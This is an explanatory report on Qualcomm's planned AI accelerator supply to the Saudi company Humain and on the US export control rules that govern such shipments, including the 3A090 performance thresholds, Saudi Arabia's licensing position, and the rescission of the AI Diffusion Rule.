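# Qualcomm's Gulf AI chip deals and US export control policy

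## What has Qualcomm agreed to supply to Humain, and how much has been delivered?

Humain, a Saudi artificial intelligence company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, plans to install 200 megawatts of Qualcomm systems, which would fill roughly a thousand server cabinets. Humain builds data centers, sells cloud computing and develops Arabic language models. It is Qualcomm's first announced data center customer. Qualcomm, an American chip company, earns most of its money from smartphone processors and modems and is now trying to build a second business in data centers.

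Qualcomm has agreed to supply Humain with AI accelerators, which are chips built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known examples. Training is the process of creating a model. Running the trained model to produce answers, as happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question, is called inference. Qualcomm designed its accelerators for inference.

Accelerators above certain performance thresholds need an export license before they can go to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issues these licenses, which permit shipment of a controlled item to a named recipient, often with conditions. A deal between Qualcomm and Humain therefore does not by itself mean that any chips will reach Saudi Arabia.

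### The three announcements of 2025

Qualcomm and Humain first signed a memorandum of understanding, a preliminary agreement that normally records intentions rather than obligations. They signed it in Riyadh at the Saudi-US Investment Forum, during President Trump's official visit, "with the intent to enter a strategic collaboration" (Qualcomm, 2025). The announcement by HUMAIN (2025) is dated 13 May 2025.

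Under the memorandum, the two companies "intend to" build data centers in Saudi Arabia for what they call hybrid AI, in which a phone or laptop does some of the inference and a data center does the rest. Qualcomm would develop and supply accelerators and general-purpose processors (CPUs) for Humain's cloud. The companies would also adapt Humain's Arabic models, ALLaM, to devices with Qualcomm chips. Separately, Qualcomm would work with the Saudi communications ministry on a center for chip design and the training of local engineers. The announcement contained no chip model, quantity, price or delivery date.

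The companies first gave a quantity five months later, in *HUMAIN and Qualcomm to deploy AI Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia* (2025), dated 27 October 2025 on PR Newswire. They announced a program built on two new Qualcomm products, the AI200 and the AI250. According to the version Qualcomm published, Humain "is targeting 200 megawatts starting in 2026" of racks (server cabinets installed as a unit) containing these products. This is a target set by Humain, the buyer, and Qualcomm did not promise to deliver that amount. The companies gave no end date and did not say how the total would be split between AI200s and AI250s.

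In November 2025 Qualcomm announced plans to open an AI engineering center inside Humain's premises in Riyadh that December. Its engineers would help Humain run models on Qualcomm hardware, adapt products for customers and train staff. Qualcomm said the center would support Humain's "roll-out" of 200 megawatts, which was slightly firmer language than a month earlier, when the companies had described a target. Nothing else in the announcement suggests that the commitment had changed.

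None of the three announcements commits Humain to buying a stated number of racks, or Qualcomm to delivering them by a stated date. The companies may well have a private purchase contract, since such terms are often kept confidential, but the announcements don't disclose one or mention an export license. All three concern Saudi Arabia, and none names a buyer or a site in the United Arab Emirates.

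Qualcomm has used much firmer language about other customers. On its earnings call of 29 July 2026, chief financial officer Akash Palkhiwala told analysts that Qualcomm had purchase orders for custom chips from two large cloud companies and had already started producing the silicon wafers (Qualcomm, 2026). Qualcomm has published no comparable statement about orders or production for Humain.

### What the AI200 and AI250 are

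Both products are racks of accelerator cards for inference, and their main selling point is memory. A language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, must stay in memory while the model runs, and the chip has to read a large share of them to generate each fragment of text. Memory capacity therefore limits how large a model can fit, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from memory, limits how fast it generates text.

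Qualcomm's AI200 uses LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which is slower than the high-bandwidth memory in most leading accelerators but cheaper and easier to install in large amounts. Each card supports 768 gigabytes of it, according to WebWire's *Qualcomm and Cirrascale Collaborate to Advance Next-Generation, Energy-Efficient AI Inference*, a company release of 17 November 2026. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it would fit on two cards. The rack uses direct liquid cooling and supports confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while the chip processes it.

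The AI250 is meant to fix the weakness in speed. It uses a technique Qualcomm calls high-bandwidth compute, which places computing circuits directly against dense memory to shorten the distance data travels. In *Investor Day 2026* (2026), a June presentation, Qualcomm estimated that the AI250 would have 18 times the AI200's effective memory bandwidth per card, though it had not yet demonstrated the chip.

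The schedule matters more to Humain than the specifications. When Qualcomm launched the products in October 2025, it planned to make the AI200 commercially available in 2026 and the AI250 in 2027. The June 2026 presentation scheduled the accelerator line as a whole for the second half of fiscal 2027. It also appears to show the AI200 at the sampling stage, when customers receive early units to test, in fiscal 2026. According to Qualcomm's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in September, so fiscal 2027 began on 28 September 2026 and its second half begins at the end of March 2027.

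By July 2026 the first generation of high-bandwidth compute had reached tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, expected to demonstrate working silicon "in the coming quarters" and to launch the first product in mid-2027. The AI250 depends on that technology, so Humain cannot have received AI250s in any quantity by December 2026. Any Qualcomm racks that reached Riyadh in 2026 would have been AI200s.

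### What 200 megawatts would amount to

Qualcomm said at launch that a rack consumes 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power 1,250 racks.

That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that all the power goes to Qualcomm's racks. A data center also uses power for cooling and loses some in conversion and backup equipment. If total power were 1.3 times the power that reaches the computers, a plausible assumption for a hot climate but not a figure from Humain, about 154 megawatts would reach the computers, enough for about 960 racks. If storage, network switches and ordinary servers outside the racks used a tenth of that power, the rest would be enough for about 865 racks.

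Whether to make these deductions depends on what the companies meant by 200 megawatts. In October 2025 they described 200 megawatts "of Qualcomm AI200 and AI250 rack solutions," which seems to mean the power of the racks alone. In November Qualcomm described 200 megawatts "of data center capacity," which could include the cooling. The number of racks is also uncertain because the June 2026 roadmap includes both air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions. Air-cooled racks usually draw less power each, so Humain would need more of them to reach the same number of megawatts.

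Qualcomm gives the AI200's capacity as 43 terabytes, which equals 56 cards of 768 gigabytes each. If that describes one full rack at 160 kilowatts, 1,250 racks would contain roughly 70,000 cards, and the lower estimate of 865 racks would contain about 48,000.

At 43 terabytes per rack, 1,250 racks would need nearly 54,000 terabytes of memory, as much as about 4.5 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. On its February 2026 earnings call, Qualcomm (2026) warned of an industry-wide memory shortage and rising prices, because suppliers were moving production toward high-bandwidth memory for AI data centers. The company was talking about its phone business, but LPDDR belongs to the same broad family of memory chips, so the shortage will probably also affect an accelerator that uses this much of it.

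### Deliveries by December 2026

No shipment of AI200 or AI250 racks to Humain has been publicly confirmed. Humain may still have received some hardware, since chip companies don't announce every delivery and early test units could have gone to the engineering center in Riyadh. But Qualcomm's statements over the past year suggest that a large deployment is still to come.

In late 2025, Amon projected that data-center revenue would ramp up in fiscal 2028 and thought the Humain engagement would probably pull sales forward into fiscal 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon*. That is barely compatible with Humain's target of "starting in 2026," because fiscal 2027 begins at the end of September 2026, overlapping with calendar 2026 for only three months.

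By the summer of 2026 Qualcomm was presenting other customers as the foundation of the business. In June Qualcomm (2026) raised its fiscal 2029 target for revenue outside handsets to $40 billion, with more than $15 billion of that from data centers. On the July call it said its custom chips would bring in their first data-center revenue in the December quarter, from the two cloud companies, and it scheduled its own AI accelerators for fiscal 2027. Nobody on the call mentioned Humain, a 200-megawatt buyer, even when an analyst asked whether there could be more than two customers. Amon replied that many potential customers wanted to see working silicon before they decided.

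Amon did mention Humain two months later, in an interview with the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), published on 26 September. He called Humain the company's first customer when Qualcomm "began developing its vision and products" for the data center. This describes who signed up first, so Humain could still be waiting for its chips while cloud companies that signed up later receive theirs sooner. Qualcomm was also adding large customers. Earlier that month, *Qualcomm inks AI chip, optical networking deal with Amazon* (Deutscher, 2026) reported an agreement with one of the world's biggest cloud providers.

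In the meantime, the two companies unveiled the Horizon Ultra, a laptop built around Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite processor, at a Saudi technology event on 31 August 2026, with sales to businesses due to start on 20 September. The Japanese outlet ケータイ Watch, in *QualcommとHUMAIN、「Snapdragon X2 Elite」搭載AIパソコン発表* (2026), also reported that Adobe would move AI workloads onto infrastructure that Humain is building. Qualcomm's *Q2FY26 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that the company had already cited Humain's agent software, Humain One, in April as one of the programs running on its laptop chips. The laptop's processor is not a data-center accelerator, and neither the laptop nor Adobe's plan counts toward the 200 megawatts.

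Qualcomm's results for the quarter that ended on 27 September 2026 show no sign of a large accelerator sale. EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports chip revenue of $5.137 billion from handsets, $1.990 billion from cars and $1.888 billion from connected devices, a total of $9.015 billion. Adjusted company revenue was $10.442 billion. The remainder, about $1.43 billion, is close to the $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion that Qualcomm had forecast from patent licensing alone, so any data-center sales in the quarter were either small or recorded in one of the other lines. Qualcomm included data-center sales in its chip forecast for the December quarter and repeated its $5 billion target for fiscal 2027.

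Amon told analysts on the November call that supply was holding the company back: "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue" (Wheatley, *The chips are down*, 2026). He did not apply the remark to Humain in particular.

The clearest evidence about the AI200 itself came on 17 November 2026, when Qualcomm and the cloud company Cirrascale opened the system to "select customers" for evaluation, so working hardware exists outside Qualcomm's laboratories. Customers can test their own models on it and then move into production, but a product still being evaluated is some way from a thousand-rack deployment.

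*Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Faces Its First Real Data Center Test On February 2* (Prior, 2026) reported on 4 December that Qualcomm had begun shipping AI processors. The timing matches the shipments Qualcomm had promised its two custom-chip customers for that quarter, so the report is weak evidence that any processors reached Saudi Arabia. Qualcomm's results on 2 February 2027 will be the first to cover the period.

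Humain also has other chip suppliers. Systems with accelerators from AMD, another American chip company, went live for Humain in August 2026. In October, Humain expanded its business with Nvidia by up to 84 megawatts. That figure is an upper limit on planned capacity and, like Qualcomm's 200 megawatts, is little indication of how much is running.

Still, Humain has already put another American supplier's accelerators into service, so it can evidently handle the installation. Qualcomm's slower pace is more likely due to its own product schedule, since customers are only now testing the AI200 and the AI250 is not due until mid-2027. Licensing could be adding to the delay. Other suppliers' approvals would not cover Qualcomm's chips, because a license applies to a particular item going to a particular recipient.

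## When does an AI chip bound for Saudi Arabia need a US license?

An exporter almost always needs a US license to send a leading data-center accelerator to Saudi Arabia, even if the chip was made in Asia. The requirement is in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The need for a license depends on whether the EAR cover the chip, whether it is powerful enough to be on the control list, where it is going, who will use it, and whether an exception applies.

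### Chips made outside the United States

Qualcomm designs its chips and pays other companies, mostly in Asia, to manufacture them. An accelerator could therefore travel from Taiwan to Riyadh without entering the United States. The EAR would still cover it under the foreign direct product rule, which treats a foreign-made chip as a US-controlled item if its maker used certain US technology or software, or used factory equipment that is itself a product of US technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on such equipment.

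In 2022, BIS applied a version of this rule to advanced AI chips bound for China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the rule to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule now applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised the chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

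BIS penalizes companies that get this wrong. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two recent cases. In June 2026 BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million over German-made sensors and software for Huawei, the Chinese telecom company, because the plants relied on equipment derived from US technology. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million. It had moved the assembly and testing of partly US-made machines to South Korea and wrongly concluded that this made them foreign goods. Assembling Qualcomm's racks in a third country would probably not take them outside the EAR either.

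### The performance thresholds

The control list's entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. It relies on two measurements, which BIS defines in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network requires. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations in their datasheets. The exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip works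 at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed that the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but the exporter has to use the speed without skipping.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that compute) with modern, three-dimensional transistors count toward the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding memory or dies with older, flat transistors to the same package.

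A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

These thresholds date from October 2023. BIS amended other parts of the control list in November 2026, but did not mention any change to the thresholds in its summary of that rule.

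A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 600 × 8, or 4,800, which puts it in the upper band whatever its size. A chip that performs 250 trillion has a TPP of 2,000, so its classification depends on the area of its logic die. If the die measures 300 square millimeters, the chip's density is 6.7, which also puts it in the upper band. At 500 square millimeters the density is 4, which puts it in the lower band. At 700 square millimeters the density is 2.9, and the chip falls outside 3A090.

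The rules treat a smaller chip more strictly than a larger one with the same computing power because a buyer who can't get one powerful chip can link many weaker ones together, and small, efficient chips are best for that. For comparison, Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the upper threshold.

The entry has no exemption for inference, but it does exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800. That exemption almost certainly covers the processor in the laptop that Qualcomm and Humain launched in August 2026, but it doesn't cover an accelerator sold in data-center racks. Mounting a controlled chip on a card or in a server doesn't avoid the controls, because related entries on the list cover computers that contain such chips.

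### Saudi Arabia's country group

BIS groups countries by its concerns about them. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, which BIS created because of concerns about missile technology. The UAE was also in D:4 until July 2026.

The original 2022 chip controls targeted China. In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement, effective 17 November, to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belong to certain groups of close US partners. The purpose was to restrict sales to countries that China could use as intermediaries (O’Melveny, *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips*, 2025). The two Gulf states came under the chip controls because they were already on a list that BIS had made for missiles.

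BIS adopted a presumption of approval for applications involving the newly added countries, so officials grant the license unless they have a reason to refuse. For China and the rest of D:5, it adopted a presumption of denial. An exporter to Saudi Arabia still has to apply and wait, and BIS can attach conditions. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS does not say how it will review Saudi applications.

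The license requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. That rule extended the requirement for upper-band chips worldwide. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it dropped the extension but kept the older requirement. The law firm O'Melveny pointed out within days that exporters still needed approval for Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

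For the next 18 months, BIS did not enforce the regulation as written. The text still required a license for every country, but BIS enforced it only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The mismatch ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the existing license requirements. Shipments to Saudi Arabia needed a license throughout.

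In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of D:4 and into a group of favored partners, but it still requires a license for advanced chips unless the recipients are UAE government agencies or companies on an approved list. The rule did not change Saudi Arabia's position.

### The buyer and the exceptions

A buyer's headquarters can trigger a license requirement even when the destination country does not. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that this applies wherever the company takes delivery. A Chinese cloud company opening a data center in Riyadh would therefore face two separate license requirements, and the 2023 presumption of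 approval would not apply to it.

The Saudi state owns Humain, so its location is what matters. American ownership would not obviously help it avoid a license requirement. In November 2026 BIS added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil and exempted companies with US headquarters, subject to reporting, but BIS describes the exemption as covering only those five countries. The same rule added a requirement for data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, which an exporter to Humain now also has to consider.

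License exceptions mostly cover lower-band chips. Under the February 2025 text of 3A090, a lower-band data-center chip can qualify for the Advanced Computing Authorized exception, which is meant for countries such as Saudi Arabia. An exporter who meets its conditions doesn't need an individual license. An upper-band data-center chip doesn't qualify for this exception or for the general exceptions for low-value shipments and shipments to friendly countries. The AI Diffusion Rule created some other exceptions for upper-band chips, but BIS removed a number of them when it rescinded the rule. Advanced Computing Authorized is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so it is probably still in effect.

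Qualcomm therefore needs a license to ship its accelerator to Humain if the chip is in the upper band. A lower-band chip might ship under the exception, and one below both bands would need no license under 3A090.

### Where Qualcomm's accelerators fall

Classifying the AI200 requires each chip's peak speed at every bit length it supports and the area of its logic dies. The memory and power figures that Qualcomm emphasized at launch aren't used in either formula.

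A speed figure for a whole card would not be enough, because the regulation adds up the processing units on one integrated circuit, and a card can hold several. Qualcomm's older Cloud AI 100 Ultra, for example, has four chips on a card. Suppose a four-chip card performs 800 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Each chip has a TPP of 1,600. If each has 400 square millimeters of logic, the density is 4, and the chips belong in the lower band, where the exception may be available. Treating the card as one chip would give a TPP of 6,400 and wrongly place it in the upper band. Dividing by the number of chips works only if they are separate, because several dies in a single package can count as one integrated circuit, and their performance is then added together.

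The best evidence on the AI200 comes from Qualcomm's plans for China. In June 2026 Amon announced Chinese versions of Qualcomm's data-center products, including accelerators that stay below the US thresholds (James, 2026, *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips*). According to Counterpoint Research's *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap at Investor Day 2026* (2026), these will include versions of the AI200, the AI250 and a later model, the AI300. Qualcomm would have little reason to design a special AI200 for China if the ordinary one were below the thresholds. This suggests that 3A090 covers the ordinary AI200, but it doesn't show which band the chip is in.

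The card's power consumption gives a rough idea of the band. If a 160-kilowatt rack holds 56 cards, each card has about 2,860 watts available. If only half of this reaches the accelerator chips, and they deliver half as much TPP per watt as Nvidia's H100, which uses up to 700 watts, the card would have a total TPP of about 16,000. Qualcomm would have to divide that among at least 11 chips to bring each below 1,600. With four chips, each would have a TPP of about 4,000 and fall in the upper band unless its logic covered more than about 680 square millimeters, which is very large for a single die.

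This estimate is based on Nvidia's efficiency, and Qualcomm may have deliberately built the AI200 with modest computing power and a lot of memory. Still, the chip probably falls in the upper band, and it would be surprising if it fell outside 3A090 entirely. The AI250 is harder to estimate because Qualcomm has yet to demonstrate it. Placing its computing circuits next to the memory won't exempt it, since 3A090 expressly includes in-memory processors.

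### Memory and the chips for China

Memory capacity, the AI200's main selling point, doesn't count toward the thresholds, so Qualcomm could double the 768 gigabytes on each card without changing its TPP or performance density. A separate part of 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory, but the AI200 uses LPDDR, and in any case that part requires a license only for Macau and country group D:5.

This gives Qualcomm some room in designing chips for China. It can reduce a chip's computing power below the thresholds without reducing its memory. That may be acceptable for inference, where memory is often the tighter limit. It can also lower the density by using a larger die, though this makes each chip more expensive.

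Qualcomm already seems to have a large customer for such chips. TrendForce cites a late May 2026 Bloomberg report that Qualcomm has a deal to supply ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, with custom AI chips that comply with the thresholds. Counterpoint Research also describes large purchases by ByteDance but calls the chips off-the-shelf, so it isn't clear how much Qualcomm is customizing them.

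The thresholds are the same for every country, so a version of the AI200 that needs no 3A090 license for China would need none for Saudi Arabia either. Humain could in principle buy that version if a license for the ordinary one were delayed, though it would get less computing power from each chip. Nothing in the companies' announcements suggests they plan to do this.

Memory bandwidth does affect how BIS reviews license applications for more powerful chips bound for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review of some applications to export to China that the agency would previously have presumed to deny. BIS now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, among other conditions, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License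 Review Policy for Exports* (2026). These limits don't determine whether a sale to Saudi Arabia needs a license.

### What Qualcomm tells investors

Qualcomm's July 2026 quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists the EAR among the general risks to the company's business. Investors can't tell from this warning whether Qualcomm has applied for a license to supply Humain, or whether BIS has granted one.

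The government might not disclose a license either. BIS said in its 2023 rule that the law requires it to withhold certain licensing information, partly to protect confidential business information, unless it decides that disclosure is in the national interest. The Commerce Department has announced some Gulf approvals, but a license for Qualcomm's racks could exist without any public record. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that Qualcomm has no license.

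Qualcomm's report is more specific about a license that the Commerce Department revoked in May 2024. For several years, the license had let Qualcomm sell 4G phone chips and some other products to Huawei despite US restrictions on Huawei. Huawei is a much more sensitive customer than Humain, but BIS could also revoke a license for Saudi Arabia after Humain had built data centers for Qualcomm's racks and installed only some of them.

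## What changed in May 2025, and what has Washington approved for the Gulf since?

On 13 May 2025, the day Qualcomm and Humain announced their memorandum in Riyadh, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have limited how much AI computing power Saudi Arabia could import through 2027, and Humain's 200 megawatts of Qualcomm racks might have used up the country's whole basic allowance.

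### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

BIS issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration. According to its text, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials wanted to control the spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. They feared such models would help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. But they also expected large benefits in areas such as healthcare and education if trusted operators ran the models securely, so BIS rationed chip exports to most of the world instead of banning them.

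The rule exempted 18 close allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, from the limits and barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia. About 120 countries in between faced a cap, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among them.

BIS set the cap in total processing performance, the measure it already used to classify chips. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. There were several ways to buy outside this allowance or enlarge it:

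| Route | Who could use it | Approximate limit, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Most buyers in the middle tier | 1,700 per buyer per year |
| Ordinary license | Most buyers in the middle tier | A share of the country's 50,000 |
| Agreement with Washington | A middle-tier government | 100,000 for the country |
| National validated end user | A company approved for a particular country | 320,000 per company by the end of 2027 |
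| Universal validated end user | A company based in the US or a close ally | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-tier country |

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can supply it without a new license each time. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips that a company bought under ordinary licenses counted against the host country's allowance. Once approved as a validated end user, the company received its own allowance, and its later purchases no longer counted against the country's.

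Humain and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 could have applied for national status, but not for universal status, because neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE was on the list of close allies. Microsoft or Google could have applied once and then built in many countries. The rule would have made it easier for an American cloud company than for a Saudi company to open a large data center in Riyadh.

Humain would probably have needed national status to buy all the Qualcomm AI200 cards it planned. At roughly 16,000 TPP per card, the estimate used earlier, its 48,000 to 70,000 cards would total between 770 million and 1.1 billion TPP. Saudi Arabia's basic allowance was 790 million for all buyers and all chipmakers. The estimate could easily be wrong by half, and the cap applied only to upper-band chips.

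The rule also controlled model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted models whose weights were already public. According to the law firm Steptoe, these would have been the first US export controls on model weights. A Gulf company could still have used an American model over the internet, but would have needed permission to hold a copy on its own servers.

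### The objections and the reversal

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it came out, arguing that worldwide controls would weaken American companies without making the country safer. TechRound reported that chip companies also warned that tight limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Poland and Switzerland protested their placement in the middle tier, and the European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members worse than others. The Gulf states had more at stake than most because they had the money and energy to build far beyond the cap.

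BIS adopted both complaints in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status." Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission and, at some later date, a replacement.

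Companies were due to start complying with the rule two days later, on 15 May, when the public comment period also ended. The rule had been in effect since January, but until the compliance date companies could use its new exceptions without obeying its new restrictions.

BIS took 18 months to publish the rescission. It sent a draft rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Biden rule and set up a simpler system for exporting AI technology securely. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. Freifeld (2026) called the withdrawal the administration's latest backpedaling on the subject in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

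The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access, meaning the use of a chip's computing power over a network. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation, and it suggests that BIS was no longer leading the policy.

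The November rule removed the country allowances, the control on model weights and most of the exceptions. It kept a few parts of the Biden rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster.

It is debatable whether this counts as the promised replacement. The November rule adds restrictions aimed at China and at countries where BIS fears diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to forbidden users. It doesn't specify how much computing power a Gulf country's companies may buy, or what a company must do to qualify for more. As of December 2026, the 2023 license requirement still applies to Saudi Arabia, but there is no published cap on the total. The rule could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

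### The Gulf agreements of 2025

President Trump was in Riyadh on the day BIS abandoned the rule, and several American chip companies announced deals with Humain during his visit. Nvidia planned a first phase of 18,000 GB300 accelerators from its Blackwell generation, and AMD planned up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years.

Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, with 25 times the power Humain plans for Qualcomm's racks. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate data centers there. OpenAI later joined a group of companies planning the first gigawatt, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

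None of these announcements was a license, and the first approvals took months. Microsoft disclosed that in September 2025 the Commerce Department approved licenses for the company's own data centers in the UAE. The licenses covered Nvidia GB300s with the computing power of 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Microsoft received permission to bring new chips into the UAE before G42 did.

G42 and Humain received their approvals on 19 November 2025, during Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the United States since 2018. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)," subject to security and reporting requirements. The department linked the approvals to new AI partnership agreements with both governments. Salaam Gateway reported that the UAE's ambassador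 in Washington said the authorization followed "sustained engagement" between the two governments.

KFGO, an American radio station's news site, valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. It also reported that Humain had announced plans earlier that day to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The approval covered about 6% of that number.

Even so, it was a large quantity by the standards of the Biden rule. Nvidia rates each GPU in the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 60,000. The ceiling for Humain is therefore about 2.1 billion TPP, or 2.7 times the basic allowance for all of Saudi Arabia through 2027. The ceiling could be higher, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs, and the department didn't specify which it meant. Under the Biden rule, Humain could have bought this much as a national validated end user, but only after BIS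 vetted it.

### Approvals and purchases in 2026

In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of favored partners, which gave the country's government agencies and approved companies something close to standing approval. Humain's suppliers still need individual approvals.

Humain has still received new hardware. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the AMD systems that went live in August use MI355X accelerators and serve customers in Saudi Arabia "and beyond." The MI355X is far above the upper threshold, so someone must have had a license to export it. The terms of that license and the quantity it covers remain unclear.

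Humain's October expansion with Nvidia would add about 27,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Blackwell chips are due from the fourth quarter of 2026, and the next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). This purchasing plan doesn't show that BIS has approved all the chips.

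Humain's ownership has also changed since Washington approved it as a buyer. The Public Investment Fund was the sole owner until Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, bought 49% for $2.6 billion, Arab News reported on 1 November (*Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026). The Saudi state controls both shareholders, so the sale probably makes little difference to whether Qualcomm needs a license, though BIS may want to know about it when reviewing an application.

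### Do the approvals cover Qualcomm's chips?

The Commerce Department's November 2025 statement doesn't mention Qualcomm. It authorizes exports of "advanced American semiconductors" and mentions Nvidia's GB300 only to express the permitted quantity as an "equivalent" number of those chips. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) interprets this as a limit on computing power, and chips from any American company could in principle count toward it. A narrower reading is also possible, in which the department wrote "equivalent" to let Humain choose among Nvidia's own models.

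The AMD systems make the narrower reading less likely but don't rule it out. AMD's chips may have counted toward Humain's 35,000, or AMD may have obtained a separate license. Either way, Washington has been willing to let Humain have powerful accelerators from a company other than Nvidia.

Qualcomm most likely needs its own license even if the broader reading is correct, because a press release about how much Humain may buy doesn't replace one. The 35,000 figure would then be a combined limit for Humain's suppliers.

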